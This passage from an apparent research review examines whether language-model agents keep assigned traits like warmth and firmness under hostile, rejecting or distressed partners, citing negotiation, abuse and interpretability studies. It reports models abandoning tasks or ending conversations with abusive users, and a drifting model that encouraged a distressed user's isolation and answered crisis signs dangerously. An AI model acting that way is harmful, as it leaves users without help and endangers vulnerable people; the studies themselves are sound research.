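| GPT-4o mini | own agreeableness −1.47, own extraversion +1.40, own neuroticism +1.41, partner's conscientiousness −1.42 | own agreeableness −1.37, partner's extraversion +1.56 | own agreeableness +1.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | own agreeableness −3.39, own neuroticism +2.96, partner's neuroticism −2.78 | own agreeableness −2.45, own neuroticism +1.02 | none |
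| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | none | own extraversion +4.13, partner's extraversion +2.85 |
| People | none | none | none |

Agreeableness is the trait closest to warmth, and assigning more of it made GPT-4o mini and Claude less likely to escalate. In all three models, it also made agents more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, by 1.0 to 1.5 points per unit. Among people, answering cooperation with cooperation depended instead on their own openness (+4.0) and the partner's conscientiousness (−5.0). So an instruction to be agreeable still affects how an agent acts during a quarrel, at least when averaged over the whole exchange. This is some of the best evidence for Vaccaro and Curhan's position, but it is far from enough to support their claim that agents stay warm.

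The effects are modest. If one unit is one of the six levels, going from the least to the most agreeable profile lowers escalation by about 12 points in Claude and 7 in GPT-4o mini. Playing the seller instead of the buyer raises it by about 14 points in Claude and 22 in GPT-4o mini. Sellers can cite the no-refund rule, and citing it counts as competing. The position an agent has to defend thus affects its tactics more than its assigned personality does. In Gemini, agreeableness has no significant effect on escalation, and the estimate is positive (+0.92), the opposite of the expected direction.

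Some of the listed effects are probably flukes. Each model's results include 60 tests, covering ten traits and six measures of tactics, and about three would come out significant by chance. The effects of agreeableness on Claude's escalation and on GPT-4o mini's de-escalation remain significant after a strict correction for this, but its effect on GPT-4o mini's escalation does not.

The human data on escalation are too noisy to show that models and humans differ, although Kwon and colleagues interpret the lack of trait effects in people as such a difference. The human estimate for agreeableness is −0.73, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true human effect could be zero or as large as Claude's.

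Agreeable and disagreeable agents also had different priorities. In the human data, agreeable people cared more about the apology, so the researchers gave agreeable agents a higher weight on it. This may partly explain why agreeable agents scored lower, by 2.5 to 4.5 points out of 100 per unit of agreeableness in the three models, while no trait affected people's scores. An agent that puts many of its points on an apology loses a lot when the other side won't apologize. Giving in too easily would also lower the score, and an operator who wants a warm purchasing agent would need to know which caused the lower scores.

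### Change within the dispute

An escalation ratio calculated over a whole dispute can't show drift. Suppose an agreeable agent escalates at 10% of its opportunities in the first half of a dispute and 30% in the second, while a disagreeable one escalates at 30% throughout. If the opportunities are evenly spread, their overall ratios are 20% and 30%. The regression would correctly show that agreeableness lowers escalation on average, but not that the trait stopped making a difference halfway through.

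Kwon and colleagues charted how tactics changed over the stages of a dispute. People began with facts, then moved to needs, proposals and concessions. The models mostly made proposals from the start, conceded earlier than people, and kept conceding. GPT-4o mini appealed to rules and fairness at a high rate throughout. The charts cover agents with high levels of a trait and don't compare them directly with low-trait agents, so they show how models argue but not how long an assigned personality lasts.

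The prompt may also partly explain the early concessions, because it instructed agents always to offer a trade-off when they rejected an offer and to change their strategy if the partner clearly refused on one issue. An agent with those instructions will look accommodating whatever personality adjectives it is assigned. An operator who puts a similar line next to "hold firm on price" in a purchasing agent's system prompt has assigned it two conflicting traits.

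### The same trait in four settings

If quarrels make an assigned trait especially hard to maintain, the trait should be easier to see in other conversations. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han and colleagues gave agents a high or low level of one trait at a time, described in the same words across four settings: small talk, the jersey dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. Agreeable agents were described as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic", and disagreeable ones as "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". The other agent had no assigned personality, and in the dispute the agent with the trait was always the buyer.

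The model judge's ratings of the high and low versions were closer together in the dispute than in small talk or the artwork task. They were also close together in the conversation with a distressed partner. The dispute and the distressed-partner conversation most resemble the pressure Vaccaro and Curhan had in mind.

The prompt may have had less effect in those settings, or the settings may have led every agent to say similar things, which Whole Trait Theory would also predict for people. The judge may have contributed too. Its instructions described the speaker as being in a conflict and seeking a refund, so it may have penalized harsh words less than it would have in small talk.

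The buyers' behavior separated them much more clearly than the judge's ratings did. All began by demanding a full refund. By the last turns, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of it, and disagreeable ones less than 10%. Buyers with high neuroticism also gave up very little, while those with assigned levels of openness and extraversion gave up around 20 to 25%. Agreeable buyers reached a deal in 20% of disputes and disagreeable ones in none. In the artwork task, the figures were 90% and 70%. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, so there were probably only ten conversations per condition, and 20% would mean two deals.

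These concession curves are among the few turn-by-turn results for an assigned trait in a dispute, but they are limited evidence that the trait lasted because they track total concessions. The gap between agreeable and disagreeable buyers grew as the dispute went on, whereas a fading trait might be expected to shrink it. However, a buyer who gives up 30% of the refund in the first few turns and then concedes nothing more still stands at 30% at the end. The size of each new concession would be a better measure of whether the buyer is still agreeable. The result also illustrates a problem for anyone who wants an agent to be both warm and firm, because the agreeable buyers gave up more of the refund.

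### Setting both sides independently

In all three experiments, any hostility came from the scenario and the agents themselves, and no one held the partner's hostility at a chosen level. In both Kwon studies, the two agents were also copies of one model, so an angry or conciliatory model faced a partner with the same tendency. If a model never escalates under these conditions, the reason may be that its partner never provokes it.

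The 2026 study comes closest to separating the two sides, since each agent had its own profile. The partner's assigned agreeableness had no significant effect on the agent's escalation in any of the three models. That sounds like steadiness, but it isn't the test that matters. The regression has the form

y = a + b·A + c·P

where y is the agent's escalation, A is its own agreeableness and P is the partner's (the formula leaves out the other traits and the role). This assumes that the effect of A is the same whoever the partner is. To find out whether an agreeable agent stays agreeable when the partner is not, the formula needs another term:

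y = a + b·A + c·P + d·(A × P)

If d is zero, agreeableness makes as much difference with an unpleasant partner as with a pleasant one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeable agents escalate 10 points less than disagreeable ones when the partner is pleasant, but no less when the partner is unpleasant. With equal numbers of both partners, the simpler formula would give a benefit of 5 points and hide the trait's lack of effect with unpleasant partners, which is when the operator needs it.

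Vaccaro and Curhan write that existing studies have lacked the means to vary both sides' personalities systematically, and they propose testing every combination of warmth and dominance. Their own competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, already produced much of the data needed. Every agent bargained with every other, and a model scored each agent's prompt for warmth and dominance. The prompts did affect the agents' language. For example, agents with warmer prompts expressed gratitude more often (a correlation of 0.67). But the main analysis related results only to the agent's own scores. Adding the partner's scores would be an easy first check of whether warm agents sound less warm against cold ones. It would not replace an experiment, because the entrants chose the warmth of their prompts along with everything else in them.

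For emotions, there is an experiment that varies the assignments on both sides. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions, or none, in all 36 combinations. Five models haggled over 350 real products. The prompt named the emotion, added a line on how to behave, and told the agent to show the emotion throughout the conversation. Four of the combinations form the two-by-two comparison needed to test hostility.

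| Buyer | Deals with a neutral seller | Deals with an angry seller |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned emotion | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Happy | 33.0% | 17.6% |

An angry seller roughly halved the deal rate both for happy buyers and for buyers with no assigned emotion. Happy buyers still made about twice as many deals as the others, whichever seller they faced, so the instruction to be happy kept its relative effect against an angry partner. The proportions were almost the same when Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the name of the emotion in the prompt.

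A deal rate doesn't measure warmth, though, since a buyer could grow curt with an angry seller and still accept the price. The overall rates are low partly by design, because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations. Seven human readers recognised the assigned emotion in 72 to 86% of cases, which suggests that agents did express it, but this doesn't show whether they expressed it as strongly at the end as at the start.

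Anger also had effects that an operator would not have predicted from the prompt. Angry buyers closed only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 28.9% for happy ones, because they rejected almost everything. Angry sellers were instructed to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts, but they cut their price by 11.8% of the retail price per round, nearly twice the 6.2% for sellers with no assigned emotion. They may have sounded firm while conceding on price. Sellers also conceded faster to angry buyers, at 12.7% per round compared with 6.3% for neutral ones. However, those negotiations lasted about six turns instead of eleven, so if sellers make their biggest cuts early, the shorter length alone would raise the average per round.

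*TERMS-Bench* (2026) offers a better way to control the partner. In this price-negotiation test, the counterpart follows a fixed policy, and one version plays hardball to test whether agents concede too much under pressure or hold out until the talks fail. The benchmark doesn't include personality, but an experimenter could assign agents different levels of dominance, have them negotiate with the same hardball counterpart, and attribute any difference between them to the instruction.

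Newer models could also produce different results. The models in both Kwon studies date from 2024 and 2025, and even *Deal Me Maybe*, which appeared in August 2026, used models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models that follow their system prompts more closely might keep an assigned trait better in a quarrel. They might also play an angry partner better, which would make the test harder.

Results from pairs of models may not apply to people. In simulated hiring negotiations, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that both extraversion and agreeableness strongly raised the conversation's rated warmth. In the matching study with real users, extraversion was the only personality trait with more than weak effects, and the AI's transparency mattered more. KODIS includes several hundred disputes in which a participant argued with GPT-4 because no human partner arrived in time.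 Both Kwon studies excluded these disputes to compare people with people. Repeating the disputes with assigned traits would test a warm agent against someone who is angry about the jersey and, unlike a model, has not been trained to be helpful.

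## Repeated insults and rejection

In the jersey disputes, most of the partner's anger was about a refund. Some customers attack the agent itself, calling it useless or rejecting every answer it gives. Researchers have tested how models respond to this, but nearly always without a system prompt, so the results apply to the models' default characters. Only one of the experiments below compared a model with and without an instruction to be calm, and the partner in that experiment was unusually kind.

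### From a polite request to sustained abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in five-turn conversations with an increasingly abusive user (a turn is one user message and its reply). The user opened with a neutral, harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. The next four messages, all about the same task, moved from frustration to insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. The user's messages followed a fixed script, so the abuse continued even if the model solved the problem or apologised. Each model completed 48 conversations, with eight scripts run three times each in both English and Chinese.

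A single count of refusals would mix very different replies, so the researchers used separate labels:

- Hard disengagement is an unconditional statement that the agent will not continue, with no way to resume.
- Soft withdrawal is any other step back, such as pausing or offering to continue later.
- Availability means that the reply explicitly leaves help on offer.
- Task-related work means that the reply contains something of substance, such as code, edited text or an explanation.
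- Boundary setting means that the reply addresses the user's tone or treatment of the agent.

A reply can't be labelled both hard disengagement and soft withdrawal, but the same reply can set a boundary, offer help and do some work. Three model judges labelled every reply by majority vote. The table shows how many of each model's 48 replies to the final message got each label.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task-related work | Boundary |
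|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Gemini ended half of its conversations and never mentioned the user's tone. A typical closing was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Claude Fable 5 ended none, but it stepped back in 42 and objected to the abuse in 47. It offered further help every time, yet did any work in only 7 replies. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 mostly kept working and also objected to the abuse in three quarters of their replies.

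Grok produced task-related content in reply to nearly all of the same messages, which suggests that the agent still had work it could do by the fifth message, even if it had already answered the request. Some of Grok's content may have repeated earlier answers. The judges could not tell, because they saw only the last message and the reply, and they did not check whether the work was correct.

The two GPT models differ more from each other than either does from some competitors' models. GPT-5.5 ended no conversations and worked in 38, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended 15 and worked in 12. An operator who switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the system prompt might find that its complaints agent had become much more likely to end conversations. A good system prompt might remove most of the difference, but Guey and colleagues supplied none, so their results can't show whether it would.

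None of the labels measures warmth. The coding scheme leaves out empathy, apology and humour, and it counts "I can help when you are ready" as soft withdrawal whether the rest of the reply is kind or cold. The labels do give some indication of dominance. Gemini's short closings neither resist the user nor show any friendliness, so they come fairly close to the cold, submissive reply that complementarity predicts here. An agent that objects to the insults and offers to continue is more dominant and probably warmer. On this reading, Gemini's behaviour adapts to the abusive user in a way that Claude's does not, although both have mostly stopped working.

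The counts of hard disengagement are more reliable than those of soft withdrawal. Measured against human coders, the judges scored 0.84 for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. With a single judge, Gemini's count of 24 would have been between 21 and 29, depending on the judge. A count of 0 in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the models that never ended a conversation here might occasionally do so with real users. The results apply to the models as they were in July 2026, and developers can change a model's behavior without changing the interface.

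### Late endings

None of the eight models ended a conversation in the first three turns. Across the 384 conversations, 4 replies at turn 4 and 62 at turn 5 were hard disengagements. A three-turn test would therefore have shown no difference among the models in how often they end conversations.

Models may have ended conversations late because the insults accumulated, or because the last message was the worst. The scripts can't separate these explanations because the abuse grew more severe with every turn. Sending the fifth message first would help distinguish them. In a smaller comparison, Guey and colleagues kept the user frustrated but never insulting for the whole conversation. Models ended 1 of 64 of these conversations, compared with 11 of 96 when the same two tasks came with escalating abuse. This suggests that five rounds of impatience are not enough to make most models leave, but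 the two conditions also differed in wording and in how often the messages repeated themselves.

An agent that says a conversation is over may not hold to that. The script continued after each of the four early endings, and in three of those conversations the reply at turn 5 was no longer a hard disengagement. A real customer who read that the conversation was over might have left by then.

### Rejection without insults

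A partner can also pressure an agent by politely rejecting everything it does. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested this on nine models from seven families. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching exactly 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. The prompt included a false assurance that a solution existed. Whatever the model answered, the user replied with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." In other versions, the user rejected answers to ordinary questions, including what the capital of France is, or made the rejections aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

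A model judge then looked for the most negative sentence in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10. A mild apology for repeated mistakes gets 1 or 2, and a reply in which the model gives up and says it is deeply frustrated gets 3 or 4. Scores of 5 or more count as high, and 9 or 10 means a breakdown, often into capital letters and gibberish. Making many attempts doesn't count as negative emotion. The scale measures loss of composure in the text. Longer replies probably score higher because they contain more sentences that could be the most negative.

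The average score of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, rose from 1.5 on its first reply to an impossible puzzle to 5.5 on its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations included a high score, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also apologised extravagantly, once calling its inability to solve the puzzle astounding, but stayed coherent. Some of the rare high scores for other models look like mistakes by the judge. One Qwen reply scored 7, although the published excerpt is a polite plan to start again more systematically.

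The difference between model families seems to come from the later stages of training. Soligo and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which can continue a text but have not yet been trained as assistants. All the models continued the same partly written replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed roughly similar amounts of distress. Assistant training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. After a neutral opening, the trained Gemma introduced high distress in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the trained Qwen and OLMo. An instruction to stay calm must therefore correct much more in some models than in others.

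These models are well behind the best available now. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the two Geminis in this test, answered abuse with short closings rather than long apologies. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had solvable tasks and an insulting user. Developers have also reported milder signs of distress in later models. Soligo and colleagues cite a Google safety report in which Gemini 3 Pro used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes signs of distress when the model's reasoning was conflicted. Neither example shows how the model treats a hostile user.

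A customer-service agent handling complaints can easily face a problem similar to an impossible puzzle. If company policy rules out a refund and the customer rejects every alternative, the agent has no answer that the customer will accept.

### The effect of the agent's own replies

Soligo and colleagues also checked whether length alone could explain Gemma's decline. They kept the impossible puzzles and the number of turns, but replaced each rejection with a neutral message such as "Continue" or "Okay". The average score then stayed flat at about 1.7. A long conversation and an impossible puzzle were not enough to raise the score unless Gemma was also told that it was wrong.

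Gemma's own earlier replies made the effect much larger. When the researchers kept the rejections but replaced those replies with a note that they had been omitted, the average rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By turn 5, about 14% of replies scored high, compared with roughly 80% when the earlier replies were visible. The note replaced both the failed attempts and the distress, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

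Giving the model the history as one long user message instead of separate chat messages also made little difference. In the single-message version, the average reached 5.7 at turn 8. The content of the history seems to matter more than the labels showing who wrote each part.

When an agent lapses from its assigned trait, the lapse stays in the input for every later reply. In a further test, the researchers had models continue replies that were already extremely distressed, and none consistently recovered. An agent could therefore stay calm for ten turns, slip once and remain distressed until the end. Its average score might look like a gradual loss of the trait, so a test should also report when the first lapse occurs and whether the agent recovers.

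Gemma's negative language was mostly about itself. In another test, a model playing the user had up to 20 turns to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration by any conversational means. Gemma scored highest of the open-weight models on fear, depression and frustration, but not on anger. A Gemma agent assigned to be warm might therefore stay friendly to the customer while describing itself as a failure, which could go undetected if only warmth were rated.

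Distress can also end in withdrawal. In one reply, Gemini Flash wrote that it would stop trying and would not respond to messages such as "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

### Telling Gemma that it is calm

One part of the study comes close to testing an assigned trait. Soligo and colleagues needed calm replies from Gemma to retrain it on, so they tried to get them by prompting. They added a description to the start of the initial prompt, such as "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems." It then described Gemma as not taking it personally when someone questions its work. An operator could put almost the same words in a system prompt. The researchers also added reassurance to the end of every later user message.

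In three-turn conversations about impossible puzzles, these additions reduced Gemma's average distress score from 4.3 to 2, a drop of slightly more than half if 0 means complete calm. Such a large effect from a few sentences shows that Gemma's default response to rejection can be changed.

Even so, 10.5% of the replies scored 5 or more. No model outside the Gemma and Gemini families had a rate that high, even without the additions. An operator who read a few test conversations could easily conclude that the instruction worked, then find that about one in ten replies to a dissatisfied customer showed strong distress.

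The result probably overstates the effect of the calm character description alone, because the researchers did not test it separately from the later reassurance. In one published example, Gemma is told to stay positive because finding a solution and proving that there isn't one are "both wins". This gives the model an acceptable way out of an impossible task, which the original prompt ruled out and an angry supplier is unlikely to offer.

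The conversations were also too short to show whether the calm would have lasted for eight turns or forty, since without the additions Gemma's distress was still growing well after the third turn. A stronger design would put only the description in the system prompt, leave the partner's rejections unchanged, and track the score at each turn.

This is some evidence against Vaccaro and Curhan's claim that agents can keep their profile under hostility. The agent was instructed to stay calm and had a partner who kept encouraging it, but it often didn't stay calm. However, Gemma 3 is old and was one of the least composed models in the study. A model that rarely expresses distress by default would probably do much better, with or without the instruction.

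### Assigned roles under several kinds of pressure

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) gave their agents roles and personas, then had another model put pressure on each agent for ten exchanges, using either one kind of pressure or several. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the agent kept more closely to its role and rules. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

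| Assigned role | One kind of pressure | Several kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | 0.867 | 0.693 | −0.174 |
| Financial adviser | 0.850 | 0.661 | −0.189 |
| Healthcare assistant | 0.837 | 0.634 | −0.203 |

Under the harder condition, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.712 as the healthcare assistant and GPT-4o mini scored 0.681, so Llama was not the only model with low scores. All three models date from 2024.

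The scores are a poor measure of any particular trait because they combine staying in role and consistency with obedience to rules, such as not guaranteeing investment returns. A customer support agent that promised an unauthorised refund would lose points even if it stayed warm throughout. The study also has no neutral partner for comparison, since even the easier condition puts some pressure on the agent. The decline therefore shows the effect of adding more kinds of pressure, not the full effect of a hostile partner.

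### Composure as a side effect of training

Any measure of composure has to distinguish a calm objection from an angry or despairing one. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed rules for this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Under these rules, an agent can lose composure inwards, through self-deprecation, a spiral of apologies or giving up in despair, or outwards, through sarcasm, contempt or insults aimed at the user. One ordinary apology or a calmly set boundary doesn't count. Under a related set of rules for judging threats, an agent may correct its work and warn that it will end the session if the shouting continues. This doesn't count as a threat because the warning concerns only the agent's own participation.

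The researchers used these rules to study how training data can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. They sent Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, 80 hostile messages in separate conversations with no system prompt. Some messages were in capital letters, others attacked the model personally, and others blamed it for disasters such as a deleted database. Before any retraining, the model's replies rarely showed a loss of composure, with an average score below 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

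An automated search then found 1,279 small datasets, each with about 150 examples, that increased this behaviour. This was more than for any of the other seven behaviours in the study. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but after training on it, the model answered criticism with repetitive apologies.

A company that retrains a model on its own product questions could therefore change how the model reacts to an angry customer, even if the system prompt still describes it as calm. How often this happens by accident is unknown. Ye and colleagues searched for such datasets deliberately. Many of the effects they found were modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. They tested only single messages and did not measure whether the retrained models would get worse over a long quarrel or whether a system prompt would keep them calm.

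### Giving the model a way to end the chat

When a model in the experiment by Guey and colleagues announced that it was leaving, the software still let the user send another message. Some chat applications let a model close a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes such a feature in the company's consumer chat interfaces, for extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour.

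Claude is supposed to end a conversation only when the user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect it have failed. It is not supposed to leave when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't add messages to it, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could.

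Claude's threshold for ending a conversation seems to be high. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the reporter tried to make the model end the chat, but it kept talking. This was only one informal attempt, but it fits Anthropic's expectation that almost no users will encounter the feature. The early Bing chatbot, by contrast, lost its composure and ended conversations angrily.

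The two Claude models that Guey and colleagues tested also never announced an unconditional ending to a conversation. Training to leave only as a last resort might explain this, but the experiment didn't include Claude's conversation-ending feature and can't show that the training was the cause. That feature is part of the consumer chat interfaces, so developers who build agents through Anthropic's programming interface have to decide for themselves whether an agent can end a conversation.

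### When stepping back breaks a trait

Suppose the supplier has called the purchasing agent worthless for the fifth time. The agent's operator assigned it a warm, firm personality. Of the four possible replies below, three are invented and one is Gemini's typical closing.

| Reply | Form of withdrawal | Warmth | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to settle the delivery date with you, but I won't respond to insults." | None | Kept | Kept |
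| "Let's pause here. I'm happy to continue whenever you are." | Soft | Kept | Kept, if the agent has conceded nothing |
| "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." | Hard | Lost | Unclear |
| "I'm no use to you. Please find someone better." | Hard, with loss of composure | Lost | Lost |

A warm agent can still set limits on abuse, just as a kind nurse can refuse to be shouted at. If the agent is also meant to be dominant, setting a boundary is close to what its assigned profile predicts, while silently accepting every insult would be warm but submissive. Firmness is harder to judge when an agent leaves, because walking away can be a strong move in a negotiation or a way to avoid negotiating.

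Availability is arguably part of warmth, so an agent seems less warm if it withdraws at the first sharp word or gives the supplier no way back. This argument is less convincing when the abuse has continued for several turns and the agent offers to resume. The offer also has to be real, which an experimenter can check by having the supplier apologise in the next message and seeing whether the agent returns to work and is as friendly as before. The scripts used by Guey and colleagues stopped at the fifth message, so they can't show whether Claude Fable 5 would have accepted an apology.

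An agent can also keep its trait and fail at its job. Claude Fable 5 always offered more help but rarely provided any in the same reply. A shop might accept that if most customers calm down and return, but if they leave, their complaints go unresolved. The operator therefore needs to measure the help an agent provides separately from its warmth, so as not to mistake a drop in help for a drop in warmth.

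The most useful next experiment would repeat the abuse scripts with warm, cold and unassigned versions of each model. If a warm Gemini and a cold one both ended 24 of 48 conversations, the assigned trait would have no effect on how often the agent ended them, though it might still affect how the agent phrased the endings. If the warm version ended 5 and the cold one 30, ending a conversation would partly reflect the assigned trait, and the warm version's lower rate could be a sign that its warmth was holding.

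Judges would also have to rate the closing messages. Otherwise, a model that coldly ended half of its conversations could still get an excellent score for warmth.

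## Partners in distress and emotional appeals

Some partners put pressure on an agent without hostility, by confiding in it or pleading with it. The purchasing agent's supplier, for example, might write that the business is failing and that its owner can't sleep. The agent might then depart from its usual manner and, if it is supposed to be firm, might also give in. There is good evidence that distress affects a model's manner, but it comes from models with no assigned trait. The evidence on giving in is thinner and mostly indirect.

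### Measuring distance from the default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For every token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues used these to measure how far a model is from its default character, in four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost. Under every prompt they asked the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
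2. A judge model identified the replies in which the model had really taken on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over those replies for each role, and then over all the roles that the model had fully played.
4. They asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those activations too.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

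v = (average in the default character) − (average across played roles)

If h is the average of the activations in a new reply, its projection on the axis is

p = (h · v) / |v|

A high projection means the model's internal activity resembles its activity in the default character, and a low one means the activity is closer to role-play.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the default average is (5, 2) and the role average is (1, 2). The axis points along the first dimension, and the default has a projection of 5. A reply at (2, 2) has a projection of 2, so it has moved towards role-play. A reply at (5, 9) still has a projection of 5, even though its second number has changed a lot, because the projection measures only movement along the axis.

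The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues artificially shifted the activations away from the default end, models more readily took on the character in their prompt. When told it was a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after the shift it introduced itself as a developer with over a decade of experience.

### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then tracked the projection through conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns playing the user, so that the result would not depend on how one model played the user. The model under test had no system prompt.

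In coding and writing conversations, the projection drifted slightly but stayed in the default range. It fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

To find out which messages caused the drift, the researchers grouped the user's messages by meaning and checked which groups came before the lowest projections. One such group was emotional disclosure, as when a user describes taking a pottery class with badly shaking hands. In the others, users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience is like, or requested writing in a particular voice. Technical questions, how-to questions and requests for edits kept the projection high.

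Distress is therefore one of several causes, and the experiment doesn't isolate it. Therapy-like conversations differ from coding ones in topic and the kind of help the user wants, as well as in emotion. A better comparison would have one user ask calmly how to support a grieving friend and another describe their own grief.

The result for coding also has limits. Ding and colleagues found that much longer programming sessions moved most models away from the usual assistant manner, although they measured this with personal questions rather than the coding replies.

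### The latest message or the whole conversation

If distress has a cumulative effect, the tenth sad message should affect a model more than the first. The order should matter much less if the model reacts only to the latest message. Lu and colleagues looked for evidence by using text embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the projection of the next reply and how much that projection had changed since the previous reply.

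The latest message predicted the projection well, accounting for 53% to 77% of its variation (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). It predicted the change in projection poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message rather than on its previous position.

The low figure for change looks odd at first, but it is what a purely reactive model could produce. Suppose the latest message fully determines the projection, and the projections of successive replies have a correlation of r, because people tend to stay on a subject. The change then depends on the previous message as much as on the latest one. The share of the variation in change that the current projection can account for is

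(1 − r) / 2

With r = 0.8, this comes to 0.10. If the effects of successive messages instead added up, each message should predict the change in position well and the position itself less well. The results are the reverse, which is evidence against the simplest version of accumulated wear.

These results don't rule out wear altogether. Some of the high R² may arise simply because an embedding easily distinguishes a message about grief from one about a software bug, and the two kinds of conversation have different average projections. The latest message also reflects the conversation so far, since people rarely start with what they would confide on turn 12. Sending that message at the start of a new conversation would show how much of its effect depends on the eleven turns before it.

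The reactive explanation is more hopeful for an operator, because an agent should return to its usual manner once the supplier goes back to discussing delivery dates. But Gemma's distress after repeated rejection depended heavily on its own earlier replies as well as the latest message. The two findings are compatible, because the Gemma study scored the wording of replies and this one measured internal activity.

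### Why moving away is not the same as turning cold

A model that moves away from its default character may become colder, warmer or neither. In the two-dimensional example, warmth could be the second number, which the projection leaves out.

Lu and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which the 275 roles differ. The largest closely matches the Assistant Axis. In Qwen, the third largest runs roughly from empathetic roles, such as caregiver and healer, to blunt ones, such as hacker and spy. The method makes these dimensions independent, so in Qwen much of the variation in warmth seems to be separate from the Assistant Axis.

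Some of a model's friendliness probably lies along the axis too. Lu and colleagues shifted the activations of models not yet trained as assistants towards the default end of the axis. The models then mentioned traits like friendly, kind and helpful more often when completing sentences about themselves. Moving away from the default might therefore make a model less friendly.

The published conversations with distressed users suggest the opposite. In these conversations, a simulated user grew attached to the model and increasingly isolated. As the model's projection onto the axis fell, its replies became more affectionate, and it presented itself as a special companion. It then encouraged the user to withdraw from other people and responded dangerously to signs of a crisis. Activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move along the axis, made the replies safer.

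A judge who scored only warmth might have rated these replies highly. Because an agent can become more affectionate while its judgement gets worse, an operator who assigns warmth to a support agent also needs to check whether its advice is still sound.

### From the default character to an assigned one

The tested models had no assigned trait, so the experiment can't show whether a model instructed "you are calm and warm" would have stayed that way. The three models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and Lu and colleagues note that none was a frontier model or used reasoning. The users were simulated, and a real person in distress may write less fluently and disclose less.

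There is some reason to expect the same drift in agents with a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate, interpretable features, to compare the default assistant with four role-played personas. The personas kept a substantial core of features from the default assistant, including ones for validating the user, offering help and giving reassurance. Characters in a story the model was writing lacked this core. A persona from a system prompt therefore seems to add to the default character rather than replace it, so distress that affects the default may also affect the persona.

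The same study found that features normally active in immersed role-play and storytelling can also appear in the default assistant when the emotion is strongly negative or playful. This fits the finding that models become less like their usual selves with distressed users.

The direction of drift is harder to predict for an agent with an assigned trait. Assigned traits fade towards the default character in long neutral conversations, but distress moves a model with no assigned trait away from that default. A purchasing agent that plays a strong character starts some distance from the default end of the axis. A distressed supplier might move it further away, and the length of the conversation might bring it back. The two effects could then offset each other and leave the average score level.

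### Assigned firmness

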